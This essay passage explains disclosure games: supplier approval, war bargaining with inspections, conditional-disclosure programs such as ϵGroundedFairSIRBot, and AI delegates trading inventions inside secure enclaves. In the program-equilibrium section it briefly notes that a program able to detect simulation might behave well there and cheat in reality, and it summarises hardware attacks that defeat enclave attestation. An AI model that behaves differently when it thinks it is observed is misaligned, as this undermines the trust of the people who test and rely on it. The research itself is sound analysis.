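Suppose a firm's delegate applies for a place on a client's list of approved suppliers. The firm's quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the client approves if it expects a quality of at least 0.6. If every delegate proves its firm's exact quality, the client approves the 40% of firms above 0.6. If instead the delegates of all firms above 0.2 prove only that quality is at least 0.2, the average quality of those firms is exactly 0.6, so the client is willing to approve all of them, which is 80% of firms.

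Titova and Zhang give two conditions for an outcome like this to be an equilibrium when the receiver has a limited number of choices. Each type must do at least as well as it would with exact proof, and each action the receiver takes must be at least as good for the receiver as any alternative, given the types that lead to that action. The supplier example meets both. Firms above 0.6 get the same approval as with exact proof, and the client cannot do better by refusing. A firm at 0.1 cannot prove "at least 0.2". If a delegate proves something unexpected, such as "between 0.5 and 0.9", the client assumes 0.5 and refuses.

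A firm at 0.95 has no reason to leave the pool, because approval is the best the client can offer. Milgrom's buyer, by contrast, could always respond to better evidence by buying a little more. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) shows that the seller can gain by withholding information if Milgrom's buyer has to buy whole units.

This vagueness leaves the client worse off. Suppose the client gains €10,000 from a supplier for each 0.1 of quality above 0.6 and loses €10,000 for each 0.1 below. With exact proof, approved firms have an average quality of 0.8, and the client gains €8,000 per applicant. When firms prove only that their quality is at least 0.2, the client's gains from good suppliers and losses from bad ones cancel out, so it would do just as well refusing everyone.

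Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.6 gives another equilibrium. Shishkin and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of such games, full revelation gives the sender its lowest average payoff, and each payoff between that and the sender's best occurs in some equilibrium. A legal duty to disclose can therefore help the receiver a great deal, even where voluntary disclosure could reveal everything.

The firms achieve this without committing to anything in advance. The landlord in the previous section had to commit to a rule to let the most flats, because the model had only two types. If flats differed by small degrees, the landlord could use the bills to prove that a flat was not among the coldest, and would not need to commit. Titova and Zhang show that when the receiver has two choices and types vary continuously, there is always an equilibrium in which the sender does as well as under the best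 rule it could have committed to.

Firms again have some reason to prove their exact quality when the client can offer something better than a plain yes. Suppose the client can refuse a firm, give it a trial if it expects a quality of at least 0.5, or approve it in full if it expects at least 0.75. Full approval is worth 1 to the firm and a trial 0.6. Shishkin and colleagues work out an example with these numbers. The best rule fixed in advance would put firms from about 0.17 to 0.83 on trial, but those in this group above 0.75 would then prove their exact quality and get full approval. In the firms' best equilibrium, those from 0.25 to 0.75 get a trial, while those above 0.75 get full approval along with a few from 0.19 to 0.25. The firms' average payoff is 0.609, compared with 0.6125 under the best rule and 0.4 if every firm's quality is revealed.

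### Who chooses the equilibrium?

The shopper and the supplier can each reach an equilibrium that keeps part of the secret or one that reveals everything. A delegate cannot choose between them alone, because the result depends on how the other side reads a vague statement. If the seller treats every range as its highest value, a delegate that proves "€600 to €1,200" will be charged €1,200. The shopper loses nothing by trying, since exact proof would leave no gain either. But a supplier with a quality of 0.7 that proves only "at least 0.2" to a skeptical client loses an approval it could have won by proving more.

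The client is well placed to get the equilibrium it prefers, because it can announce that it will approve only firms that prove their exact quality. Firms above 0.6 lose nothing by complying, so any firm that still sends vague proof is below 0.6, and the client is right to refuse it. Firms between 0.2 and 0.6 can win approval only if the stronger firms are vague too, but the stronger firms gain nothing from being vague.

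Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, ask whether senders could coordinate through an announcement. An equilibrium fails their test if some group of types could announce a different way of sending messages that only they are able and willing to follow, and all of them would gain if the receiver believed the announcement. In one example, a centrist incumbent knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for the voter. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the worse one and 0.9 from the incumbent, so an uninformed voter re-elects the incumbent. The voter could force the information out by taking silence to mean that, say, the left-wing challenger is better. That equilibrium fails the test because the incumbent could announce a policy of silence and would gain from it whichever challenger was better.

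The test can also rule out silence. In another example, the sender wants to prove high quality but hide an unrelated fact, and would do best on average if all types said nothing. But high-quality types can announce that they will prove their quality and nothing else, so they do not stay silent. This suits the landlord who wants to prove that a flat is warm without revealing the months it stood empty, if the evidence can separate the two.

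The test does not rule out full revelation for the suppliers. Only firms with quality below 0.6 would gain from a vaguer statement, and no group of them has a high enough average quality to win approval. The test does not apply to the shopper. Gieczewski and Titova assume that the sender's payoff from a given response does not depend on the sender's type, but a shopper's gain from a given price depends on how much they value the good.

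A small preference for openness or privacy could determine the outcome in the suppliers' case. If delegates slightly prefer to tell the whole truth, firms above 0.6 will prove their exact quality, since they get approval either way. The pool then unravels, and every firm's quality is revealed. If delegates slightly prefer to reveal as little as possible, the strong firms also gain from proving only "at least 0.2". Every firm above 0.2 could then benefit from making that statement, so full revelation would fail the test. A developer that trains delegates to be forthcoming might therefore help the client but hurt many of the principals those delegates serve.

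The same preference for the whole truth harms shoppers less. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang find that it removes only the equilibria in which some shoppers go without the licence, because these shoppers would rather prove their exact value and buy. Shoppers' average gain could still be anywhere from zero to almost €300.

Shoppers therefore need someone to set the ranges and make sellers expect them. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman suggest intermediaries or platforms that coordinate what shoppers share, and Ali, Kleiner and Zhang also mention government agencies. The choice matters because a platform that takes a percentage of sales would earn most if shoppers proved everything, since the seller's average revenue is €600 with full proof and €400 with halving ranges. A large seller might also build a reputation for charging the highest price to anyone who is vague. The models leave this out by assuming that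 the seller cannot commit to its prices in advance.

Even an intermediary that works only for shoppers would have to choose between them. Suppose that, out of 100 shoppers, 49 value the licence at €400, 34 at €800 and 17 at €1,200, figures close to an example from Ali, Lewis and Vasserman. Without evidence the seller charges €800. Two ways of grouping the shoppers are possible:

| Grouping | €400 shoppers pay | €800 shoppers pay | €1,200 shoppers pay | Average price |
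|---|---|---|---|---|
| €800 and €1,200 together, €400 alone | €400 | €800 | €800 | €604 |
| €400 and €800 together, €1,200 alone | €400 | €400 | €1,200 | €536 |

The second grouping is cheaper on average, so a principal who did not yet know what the licence was worth would choose it. A principal who already valued it at €1,200 would lose €400 under the second grouping and would want a delegate that used the first.

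## A state whose strength cannot be shown without its weak point

The shopper and the supplier could prove part of what they knew and keep the rest private, but some evidence can't be split up like that. The landlord's heating bills, for example, also showed the months when the flat stood empty. DiGiovanni and Clifton use this problem to explain what conditional disclosure can achieve. In their example, two countries dispute a territory, and one of them can prove its strength only by admitting inspectors who will also find its weak point.

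They adapt the bargaining model from Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011). One country, the proposer, offers a division of the territory. The other, the defender, can accept the offer or go to war. The winner takes the whole territory, and both sides suffer losses from the fighting. The proposer does not know whether the defender's army is weak or strong.

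### Why the proposer risks a war

A numerical example shows how this leads to war. The territory is worth 1 to either side. A weak defender wins a war with probability 0.2 and a strong one with probability 0.6, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. The proposer thinks there is a 30% chance that the defender is strong.

War is then worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to a weak defender and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to a strong one, and each accepts any offer at least that good. The proposer has two offers worth considering:

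| Share offered | Proposer's payoff against a weak defender | Proposer's payoff against a strong defender | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 (peace) | 0.3 (war) | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (peace) | 0.5 (peace) | 0.50 |

The proposer offers 0.1. A strong defender refuses and fights, and the two sides together lose 0.2 that they could have shared.

The proposer would take this risk even if it thought the defender was somewhat more likely to be strong than weak. The generous offer gives away an unnecessary 0.4 if the defender is weak, while the low offer costs the proposer only 0.2 if the defender is strong. The low offer is therefore better as long as the chance of a strong defender is below 2/3. In general, with winning probabilities *p*<sub>S</sub> and *p*<sub>W</sub> and war costs *c*₁ and *c*₂, the threshold is

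(*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub>) / (*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub> + *c*₁ + *c*₂)

Slantchev and Tarar use this model to defend the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that wars begin when both sides are optimistic about fighting. War occurs in the model only if the defender is strong and the proposer puts the chance of this below the threshold. Slantchev and Tarar count this as optimism on both sides. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay had objected in 2007 that one side can start a war alone in such models, so the other side's optimism is irrelevant. Slantchev and Tarar reply that the proposer could always have avoided war by making a larger offer, so war depends on both sides' decisions.

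### Why a strong defender keeps inspectors out

If the defender could prove its strength and nothing else, a strong defender could do so and the proposer would offer it 0.5. That would prevent a war, but the strong defender would also get 0.5 from fighting. The proposer would get all of the 0.2 saved by avoiding war, raising its payoff from 0.3 to 0.5. A strong defender therefore gains nothing by proving its strength, and any harm from doing so will stop it.

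An inspection can harm a strong defender by revealing its weak point. Suppose the weak point is either a harbour or an airfield, and the proposer thinks each is equally likely. A surprise strike on the right site raises the proposer's payoff by 0.05 and lowers the defender's by 0.15, while a strike on the wrong site lowers the proposer's by 0.1. The proposer won't strike without knowing which site is weak, because it would lose 0.025 on average. After an inspection it would know, and a strong defender that had let the inspectors in would end up with 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. The defender does better to keep them out and fight, which gives it 0.5.

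Skepticism does not push a strong defender to prove its strength here. The owner of a good van proved its grade because skeptical buyers would otherwise pay too little. The proposer already offers a silent defender no more than a weak one would accept, but a strong defender can go to war instead, which is worth 0.5 to it whatever the proposer believes. Weak defenders also keep inspectors out, so the proposer learns nothing when a defender refuses inspection and still puts the chance that it is strong at 30%.

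The weak point also creates a circle of masquerades like the one among the biased advisers. A defender with a vulnerable harbour wants the proposer to think the airfield is the weak point, and one with a vulnerable airfield wants the proposer to think it is the harbour, so no single interpretation of silence is bad for both.

Governments have faced the same problem in arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. They find that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the results to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, and this failure contributed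 to the 2003 war.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in nearly every arms negotiation between the superpowers during the Cold War. The arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

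### A deal that needs both proof and a promise

Since war with a strong defender destroys 0.2, both sides could gain from a deal. Suppose the proposer gives a strong defender 0.6 and a weak one 0.1, and does not strike the weak point:

| | Payoff without disclosure | Payoff under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Weak defender | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Strong defender | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Proposer facing a weak defender | 0.9 | 0.9 |
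| Proposer facing a strong defender | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The deal leaves nobody worse off, but it fails if the defender can claim to be strong but not prove it. A weak defender would make the same claim to get 0.6, leaving the proposer with 0.4 whichever type it faced. The proposer would rather risk war, which gives it 0.72 on average.

No other peaceful division avoids this problem. If there is peace, a defender's payoff is its share of the territory, so without proof both types would ask for the largest share on offer. A strong defender won't accept less than 0.5, so the proposer would have to give every defender at least 0.5 and could keep at most 0.5.

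Proof alone also fails, because once the inspectors had reported, the proposer could offer 0.5 and strike. The defender needs the proposer to commit beforehand to the 0.6 share and to leaving the weak point alone. Clifton describes a similar arrangement in which the two sides hold a lottery instead of fighting a war. The defender proves its strength and then has the same chance of winning the lottery as it would have had of winning the war.

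In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring side keeps an agreement only if doing so is in its interest. If an inspection shifts the balance of power too far, that side breaks the agreement to exploit its advantage, so there may be no workable deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton ask what would be possible if the parties could make binding commitments.

### Which deals conditional disclosure can support

In the formal model, each party learns its type and then submits one of the devices described in the first section. The device determines who else learns the party's type and how the party acts. All parties submit their devices at the same time and cannot change them afterwards.

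DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a *folk theorem* for this game, which is a result that describes all the payoffs that its equilibria can produce. The payoffs must meet two conditions:

- **Feasible.** Some rule for choosing everyone's actions, given everyone's true types, produces these payoffs on average. The rule can use a random signal that all parties see.
- **Interim individually rational.** If one party breaks away, the others have a punishment that leaves it no better off than the deal would have, whatever its type. "Interim" means that each party knows its own type but not the others'.

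In symbols, let *x*(*t*) be what the deal gives a party of type *t*. The others need a single punishment *τ* such that, for every *t*,

*x*(*t*) ≥ max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u*(*t*, *a*, *τ*)]

Here *a* is the party's own action, *u* is its payoff, and the average is over the other parties' types. The same *τ* has to work for every *t* because the punishers may not know the type of the party that broke away.

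The deal in the table meets both conditions. If the proposer punishes the defender by offering nothing, a weak defender gets 0.1 by fighting and a strong one gets 0.5, and neither does better than under the deal. The proposer could also use its device to threaten a random strike on the harbour or the airfield, which would lower these payoffs to 0.025 and 0.425. A proposer free to choose would not carry out that threat, because a blind strike loses on average, but a binding device would. The defender's harshest punishment is to reject every offer, which leaves the proposer with an average of 0.58, compared with 0.75 under the deal.

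A device that supports the deal follows three rules:

1. Disclose the type to every party that has submitted the agreed device.
2. If everyone has submitted the agreed device, carry out the deal.
3. If one party has submitted something else, punish it.

If everyone submits this device, they all learn each other's types and can carry out the deal. A party that submits anything else learns nobody's type and faces the punishment, which by definition leaves it no better off. With three or more parties, the others still disclose their types to one another, because they may need them to choose the right punishment. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a party less than it could secure under every punishment, because that party would submit a different device instead.

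Each device checks the other's identity rather than its decision, because neither could decide if each waited to see whether the other would disclose. Disclosure also has to be selective. In 2012, Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes studied devices that reveal types unconditionally, but DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that this leaves a party open to exploitation by the one it is trying to punish. Such devices therefore support fewer deals.

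The theorem does not guarantee that everyone gains from having devices. In the deal that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe, each defender gets a share equal to its chance of winning a war, here 0.2 or 0.6. The proposer would then average 0.68, less than the 0.72 it gets without any devices. The deal is still an equilibrium, because a defender's device that rejects every other offer would leave the proposer with only 0.58.

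### Why false claims no longer matter

A deal is *incentive compatible* if no type would gain from being treated as a different type. The deal in the table fails this test because a weak defender would get 0.6 instead of 0.1 if the proposer treated it as strong. But the agreed device discloses the defender's true type. A weak defender can submit that device and get 0.1, or submit another and face punishment, so it cannot get the strong defender's share.

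Parties that cannot prove their types are still bound by incentive compatibility, even if they can make conditional commitments. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) shows that the payoffs such parties can reach in equilibrium are those that are feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible. Commitment alone therefore does not keep the proposer and the defender from risking war.

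The same restriction limits ordinary trade. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of a good and cannot be sure that a profitable trade exists. They proved that, without an outside subsidy, no voluntary set of rules makes the two trade exactly when trade is profitable. If both valuations are evenly spread between €0 and €100, even the best rules prevent trades that would gain the two sides less than €25 in total. The average gain under those rules is about €14.10, compared with €16.70 if every profitable trade took place.

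*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies this result to AI agents. It predicts that as agents become more capable, their reasons for keeping information private will limit what they exchange more than technical constraints on communication will. With conditional disclosure, both delegates could prove their valuations to devices that must set the price halfway between the two, and every profitable trade would go ahead.

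The software shopper from the previous section could gain as well. Exact proof was useless to a shopper whose licence was worth €1,000, because the seller then charged €1,000. If the seller instead had to charge half of whatever value the delegate proved, every shopper would buy, at an average price of €300, and the seller would earn as much as it did without evidence. The shoppers' average gain would double from €150 to €300, and no shopper would do worse than without evidence. This deal also depends on proof, since every shopper would like to claim a low value.

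### When partial proof is enough

Conditional disclosure would be unnecessary if the defender could prove its strength without revealing its weak point. Suppose inspectors could watch military exercises without seeing the harbour or the airfield. Strong defenders could then prove their strength safely, and the proposer would correctly infer that any defender who refused was weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) show in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of their paper, that the weak point can stay secret in this case, because the division of the territory does not depend on it and a defender would gain nothing by lying about it.

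Sometimes the ability to prove any true statement is not enough to prevent a fight. In another of their examples, a village's warriors camp somewhere on a mountain, and those who camp higher up are tougher. If bargaining fails, an attacker drops paratroopers as near to the camp as it can guess. The villagers want the paratroopers to land high up, far from the houses. Warriors in high camps gain by proving their position, but those in low camps would rather let the attacker guess too high. Warriors at about 62% of possible camp positions stay silent, the attacker offers them nothing, and they all fight. In some of these cases a deal would be better for both sides, but it would give tougher warriors a larger share, so weaker ones would claim to be tough.

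Information can also stay hidden when nobody has a weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider a contest in which two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, as in lobbying. Suppose each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be any amount between €0 and €1 million. In one equilibrium neither firm discloses its value, and a firm that values the prize at €800,000 bids €320,000. It wins 80% of the time, so its expected gain is also €320,000. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the lower value could bid nothing and the other could win with a token bid. That would raise the €800,000 firm's expected gain to almost €640,000.

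DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that advanced AI agents may face the same problem as the defender who cannot show its strength without revealing its weak point. If an agent can prove something about itself only by sharing its source code, or all the weights of a neural network without cleanly separated parts, the other side may also learn how to exploit the agent.

### A program that discloses when its counterpart does

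The device in the folk theorem recognises only the exact device the parties agreed on. Two states that wanted the same deal but wrote their code differently would punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also design a program that responds to what its counterpart would do.

They build on a program that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ϵ. Otherwise it simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. At every level there is a chance of ϵ that the simulated program cooperates unconditionally. Each program above it then copies this, until both real programs cooperate.

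DiGiovanni and Clifton call their own program ϵGroundedFairSIRBot, where SIR stands for "strategic information revelation". It has to decide both whether to disclose and how to act. With two parties it works like this:

1. To choose an action, it simulates the other program's decision about disclosure. If the other would not disclose, it punishes.
2. If the other would disclose, it also simulates the other's action. It carries out its own part of the deal if the other would do so too, and otherwise punishes.
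3. To decide whether to disclose, it simulates both of the other program's decisions. It discloses if the other would disclose and carry out its part of the deal.
4. A shared random number between 0 and 1 at each level of simulation sometimes lets it skip these checks. If the number at its own level is below ϵ, it discloses unconditionally. If the number at its own level or the next is below ϵ, it carries out its part as soon as it has confirmed that the other discloses.

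With more than two parties, the program also discloses to those that are helping to punish someone else.

The simulations stop when two numbers in a row are below ϵ, which is certain to happen eventually. The programs have to share the random numbers because each program starts several simulations, so the number of simulations grows at every level. If each simulation drew its own number, more and more of them would have to draw low numbers at once for the simulations to stop. The programs also must not be able to detect which level they are on, because a program that could tell it was in a simulation might behave well there and cheat in reality.

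The unconditional steps create an opening for cheats. A proposer could submit a program that waits for the rare occasion when the defender discloses without checking, and then strikes. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that switching to another program gains a party at most

δ = *ū*[(1 − ϵ)⁻² − 1]

on average, where *ū* is the highest payoff any party could get in the game. In the war example *ū* is 1.05, which is the whole territory plus the gain from a successful strike. A smaller ϵ gives better protection but means more levels of simulation:

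| ϵ | Most a party can gain by switching | Average number of levels before two low numbers in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 10,100 |
| 0.001 | 0.0021 | 1,001,000 |

When ϵ is 0.1, the bound on what a cheat can gain is larger than the entire 0.2 that the deal saves. When ϵ is 0.01, the bound is small, but the simulations keep multiplying over thousands of levels, and the programs would have to reuse earlier results to get through them. The bound also doesn't limit the victim's loss, which can exceed the cheat's gain, as when a strike gains the proposer 0.05 and the defender loses 0.15.

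Later work suggests that the shared random numbers are hard to do without. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that, in games without private information, programs with a shared source of randomness can reach any feasible payoffs that are strictly better for each party than its worst punishment. Without that source, simulation-based programs cannot reach all the payoffs that programs comparing each other's code can. They have not extended these results to parties with private information to disclose.

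Another difficulty is that a party able to simulate the defender's program can also read it, and the code might contain the location of the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate module, so that a party can share only the code for its strategy. They also suggest putting the mutually inspecting copies from the first section inside a sealed box, which deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything that the other side's device refused to disclose. A secure enclave might serve as the box.

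Each side also has to know that the code it reads controls the other's behaviour. *Conditional Recall* notes that an owner may be able to change a program after the other side has inspected it. It is also unclear how to build ϵGroundedFairSIRBot with machine learning. DiGiovanni and Clifton believe that neural networks could replace the fixed parts of the program that choose actions, as Adrian Hutter did in 2021 with programs like Oesterheld's.

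### Why agents might still not disclose

Clifton gives two reasons an agent might withhold information that would prevent a conflict. The agent may be unable to prove the information, or, like the strong defender, it may be able to prove it but have no incentive to do so unconditionally. Conditional disclosure solves the incentive problem because it always makes an efficient equilibrium available. Clifton concludes that agents who do not disclose even conditionally must be unable to do so.

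This conclusion assumes that the agents find the efficient equilibrium. The war game with devices also has equilibria in which both sides ignore the possibility of a deal. The proposer gains nothing by offering to bind itself if the defender's device never discloses, and the defender gains nothing by being willing to disclose if the proposer's device never makes that offer. Clifton's full list of causes of conflict includes agents settling on an inefficient equilibrium when a better one exists, although he considers this unlikely.

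Inability could arise, as noted in the first section, because some facts can be established only by simulations that need a lot of computing power, or because early AI systems lack the skill or time to examine one another. These early systems may still be able to start destructive conflicts. Even a system that could build a more transparent successor might put it off, because a rival could gain a decisive advantage while the successor was being built.

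The agents may also make incompatible commitments. A strong defender gains from any share above 0.5, and the proposer gains from giving it any share below 0.7. Suppose the defender's device will disclose only in return for at least 0.65, and the proposer's device will promise no more than 0.55. Each device then treats the other as having deviated, and the two countries fight, although both prefer a defender's share of 0.6 to war. More proof would not help, because the countries disagree about how to divide the gains, not about any fact.

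*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how this could happen to AI systems. Two AIs can each make a successor locked into demanding 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's.

One remedy is to agree in advance on what happens when demands clash. Clifton suggests a series of fallback commitments, in which a failed round of bargaining leads to another round under different rules. The 2026 agenda focuses on *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that make everyone better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, the proposer and the defender could keep their original demands but agree to replace any resulting war with a lottery that has the same odds, which would spare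 both of them the damage of fighting. DiGiovanni warns that parties might not adopt such changes because they may already have made commitments that rule them out.

Improving AI systems' ability to commit and disclose could make conflict worse before making it better. Clifton points out that perfect commitment and disclosure would remove the conflicts caused by secrets and broken promises, but small improvements might not. An agent whose threats become more credible may make more of them, and some will lead to the conflict they were meant to prevent.

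## An inventor and an investor whose agents meet in a secure enclave

The defender in the previous section kept inspectors out because they would also have found its weak point. An inventor looking for money has a simpler problem, because the secret is what's for sale. Showing an investor how a new battery works gives the design away, whereas a seller who shows a van's certificate still owns the van.

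Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that buyers cannot know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for nothing, a problem known as Arrow's disclosure paradox. Arrow thought buyers might fall back on the average value of similar information. Christoph Schlegel and Xinyuan Sun add in *Conditional Recall* that inventors with better-than-average ideas won't sell at an average price, and as they leave the market, the average falls and more inventors leave. Unlike the best van sellers, who escaped a low average price by proving their grade, the best inventors can escape it only by not selling.

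Arrow saw some benefit in leaks, because once an idea exists, society gains the most if everyone can use it for free. But leaks also reduce the reward for coming up with the next idea. He expected patents to restore only part of that reward, because using an idea reveals some of it and employees take it with them to other firms.

### Why the inventor stays silent

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, turn the paradox into a game. An invention is worth ω if the investor backs it, and ω is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Only the inventor knows ω. The inventor can reveal any part of the invention, worth ω̂, and can develop the rest alone, which yields a fraction α₀ of its value. The investor won't put in money without seeing something, and once it has seen ω̂ it has two options:

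| Investor's choice | Inventor gets | Investor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pay *P* and invest | *P* + α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ − *P* |
| Use the idea without paying | α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ |

The investor always saves *P* by not paying, so the inventor reveals nothing.

Suppose the battery is worth €1 million with the investor's backing and €200,000 without it, so α₀ is 0.2. An inventor who reveals half of the design loses that half and makes only €100,000 from the rest. The inventor makes €200,000 by staying silent, but the €800,000 that the investor's backing would have added is lost.

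The investor may well assume that a silent inventor has nothing worth buying. That assumption cannot make the inventor reveal the secret, because an investor who knows the truth still doesn't pay, so the inventor gains nothing by correcting it.

The game leaves out reputation and the courts, which give real investors some reason to pay. The usual legal tool is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), but Stephenson and colleagues argue that NDAs protect inventors poorly, because the inventor has to notice the misuse, prove it and sue. They cite a 2009 study by Gary Dushnitsky and Myles Shaver of 1,600 start-ups, which found that many investments never happen because the entrepreneur fears imitation.

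### A deal inside the enclave

Stephenson and colleagues propose that both sides send delegates into a secure enclave. The moves are:

1. Each principal decides whether to take part. If either refuses, they are back in the game above.
2. The investor gives its delegate a budget, and the inventor gives its delegate the invention.
3. Inside the enclave, the inventor's delegate shows the invention to the investor's delegate, and the two bargain over the price.
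4. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
5. If either walks away, or time runs out, the enclave deletes everything.

The investor can no longer take the idea without paying, so this is a form of conditional disclosure. For the price, the model uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, which here splits the gain from the deal equally. The delegates choose payoffs *u*<sub>S</sub> for the inventor and *u*<sub>B</sub> for the investor that add up to ω and maximise

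(*u*<sub>S</sub> − α₀ω) × *u*<sub>B</sub>

The inventor then receives *P* = θω, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2. For the battery, θ is 0.6 and the price is €600,000, so each side is €400,000 better off than without a deal.

The inventor's payoff rises with the amount the delegate reveals, so every inventor wants to reveal everything. If enclaves became common, an investor could reasonably suspect, by the same reasoning as the van buyers, that an inventor who refused to use one had little to show. This conclusion follows from Stephenson and colleagues' result that every inventor gains by taking part, though they don't draw it themselves.

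They describe full disclosure as the only equilibrium. Strictly, there is also an equilibrium in which both sides stay out, as there was for the two countries. It is fragile, because in the model neither side risks anything by agreeing to take part.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) describes a related system in which a buyer starts a language model to inspect the information for sale and decide what to buy. That model can start other models to buy advice on the decision.

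### How valuable a secret can an enclave protect?

The guarantee is only as good as the enclave. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that any *k* of them together can reconstruct it but fewer cannot. If *k* providers collude, each gains ω/*k* if nobody notices and pays a penalty *C* if someone does. With a probability *p*<sub>*k*</sub> of detection, collusion does not pay as long as

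(1 − *p*<sub>*k*</sub>) × ω/*k* ≤ *p*<sub>*k*</sub> × *C*

Rearranging gives the most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect:

ω ≤ *k* × *C* × *p*<sub>*k*</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>*k*</sub>)

In their example there are five providers, and any three can reconstruct the secret. The chance of detecting a single breach is only 0.5%, but they assume that conspiracies are much easier to spot, so three colluding providers are as conspicuous as nine separate breaches, which gives a 4.4% chance of detection. They put the penalty at $7.5 billion, a fifth of what they estimate the whole enclave business will be worth. With these numbers, the enclaves can protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion. An inventor with a more valuable secret would reveal only the part that the enclaves can protect.

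Stephenson and colleagues call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the result is sensitive to them. If three colluding providers were only as conspicuous as three separate breaches, the limit would fall to about $340 million. Because a provider can lose its business only once, the limit should arguably apply to the total value of all the secrets a group could steal at the same time.

The formula covers providers who would lose their business, but other attackers have less to lose. In 2025 researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device inserted between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both work because current enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way. The equipment for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000, and the attack can extract the keys that sign attestations, so a compromised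 machine can still pass the check. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because its enclaves are not meant to withstand physical attacks.

An inventor should therefore not accept an enclave on the investor's premises. A guarded data centre is safer, and Stephenson and colleagues suggest requiring proof that the machine is in one. A guarded location does not stop every attack, since *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on an older generation of AMD chips.

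Even with a perfect enclave, someone on each side has to read the program that controls when the invention is released, because attestation does not prove that the code is correct (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026).

### Delegates that misjudge the price

The investor's delegate may also offer the wrong price. Stephenson and colleagues assume that it aims for θω but misses by a random amount, which is equally likely to be anything between −*E* and +*E*. If the offer is too low, the inventor's delegate refuses it and the deal fails. If the offer is too high, the investor overpays, but it never pays more than its budget, which equals the correct price for the best possible invention.

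Their formulas give the following results for inventions worth up to €1 million, when θ is 0.6 and the budget is therefore €600,000:

| Largest error | Investor's average gain without a budget limit | Investor's average gain with a €600,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| €10,000 | €97,500 | €97,500 |
| €200,000 | €50,000 | €55,600 |
| €400,000 | €0 | €22,200 |
| €600,000 | −€50,000 | €0 |

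With a limit, the investor can therefore tolerate errors up to 50% larger before the arrangement becomes unprofitable. If the inventor, working alone, could realise less than one eleventh of the value, the investor would gain on average even with errors of up to twice the price of the best invention.

In the second row of the table, even tiny errors halve the investor's gain, because half of all offers fall slightly short and the inventor's delegate rejects them. This seems to contradict Stephenson and colleagues' conclusion that budget limits and the refusal of low offers preserve most of the gains from trade. The investor could fix the problem by having its delegate aim slightly above the correct price. With errors of up to €10,000, aiming €10,000 above it would save every deal and leave the investor with about €190,000 on average. Stephenson and colleagues consider such a margin only for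 errors larger than the value of the best invention, where it does not benefit an investor who has to give the inventor more than half.

The calculations also assume that errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the invention. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that delegates may make larger mistakes about complex inventions. If the inventor's delegate were good at persuading the investor's delegate to overpay, the errors would all go in one direction, and the budget would be the investor's main protection.

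### Why not prove one property at a time?

The inventor could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the battery stores twice as much energy as existing ones, without revealing the whole design to anyone. Stephenson and colleagues see two drawbacks.

One is that the buyer may not know what to ask. In their example, a buyer sees proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel and pays for what sounds like a forklift. The product is actually an elephant, which needs 40 gallons of water a day and reacts badly to neglect. Grossman had the same worry about houses with many possible defects. A delegate that sees the elephant can immediately identify which questions matter.

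The other drawback affects the inventor, because a rival can profit from knowing that something is possible. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project kept even its successes secret, because confirming a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have steered competing programmes away from dead ends. In a similar example from Arrow, the discovery that one metal resists heat prompts other inventors to test chemically related metals.

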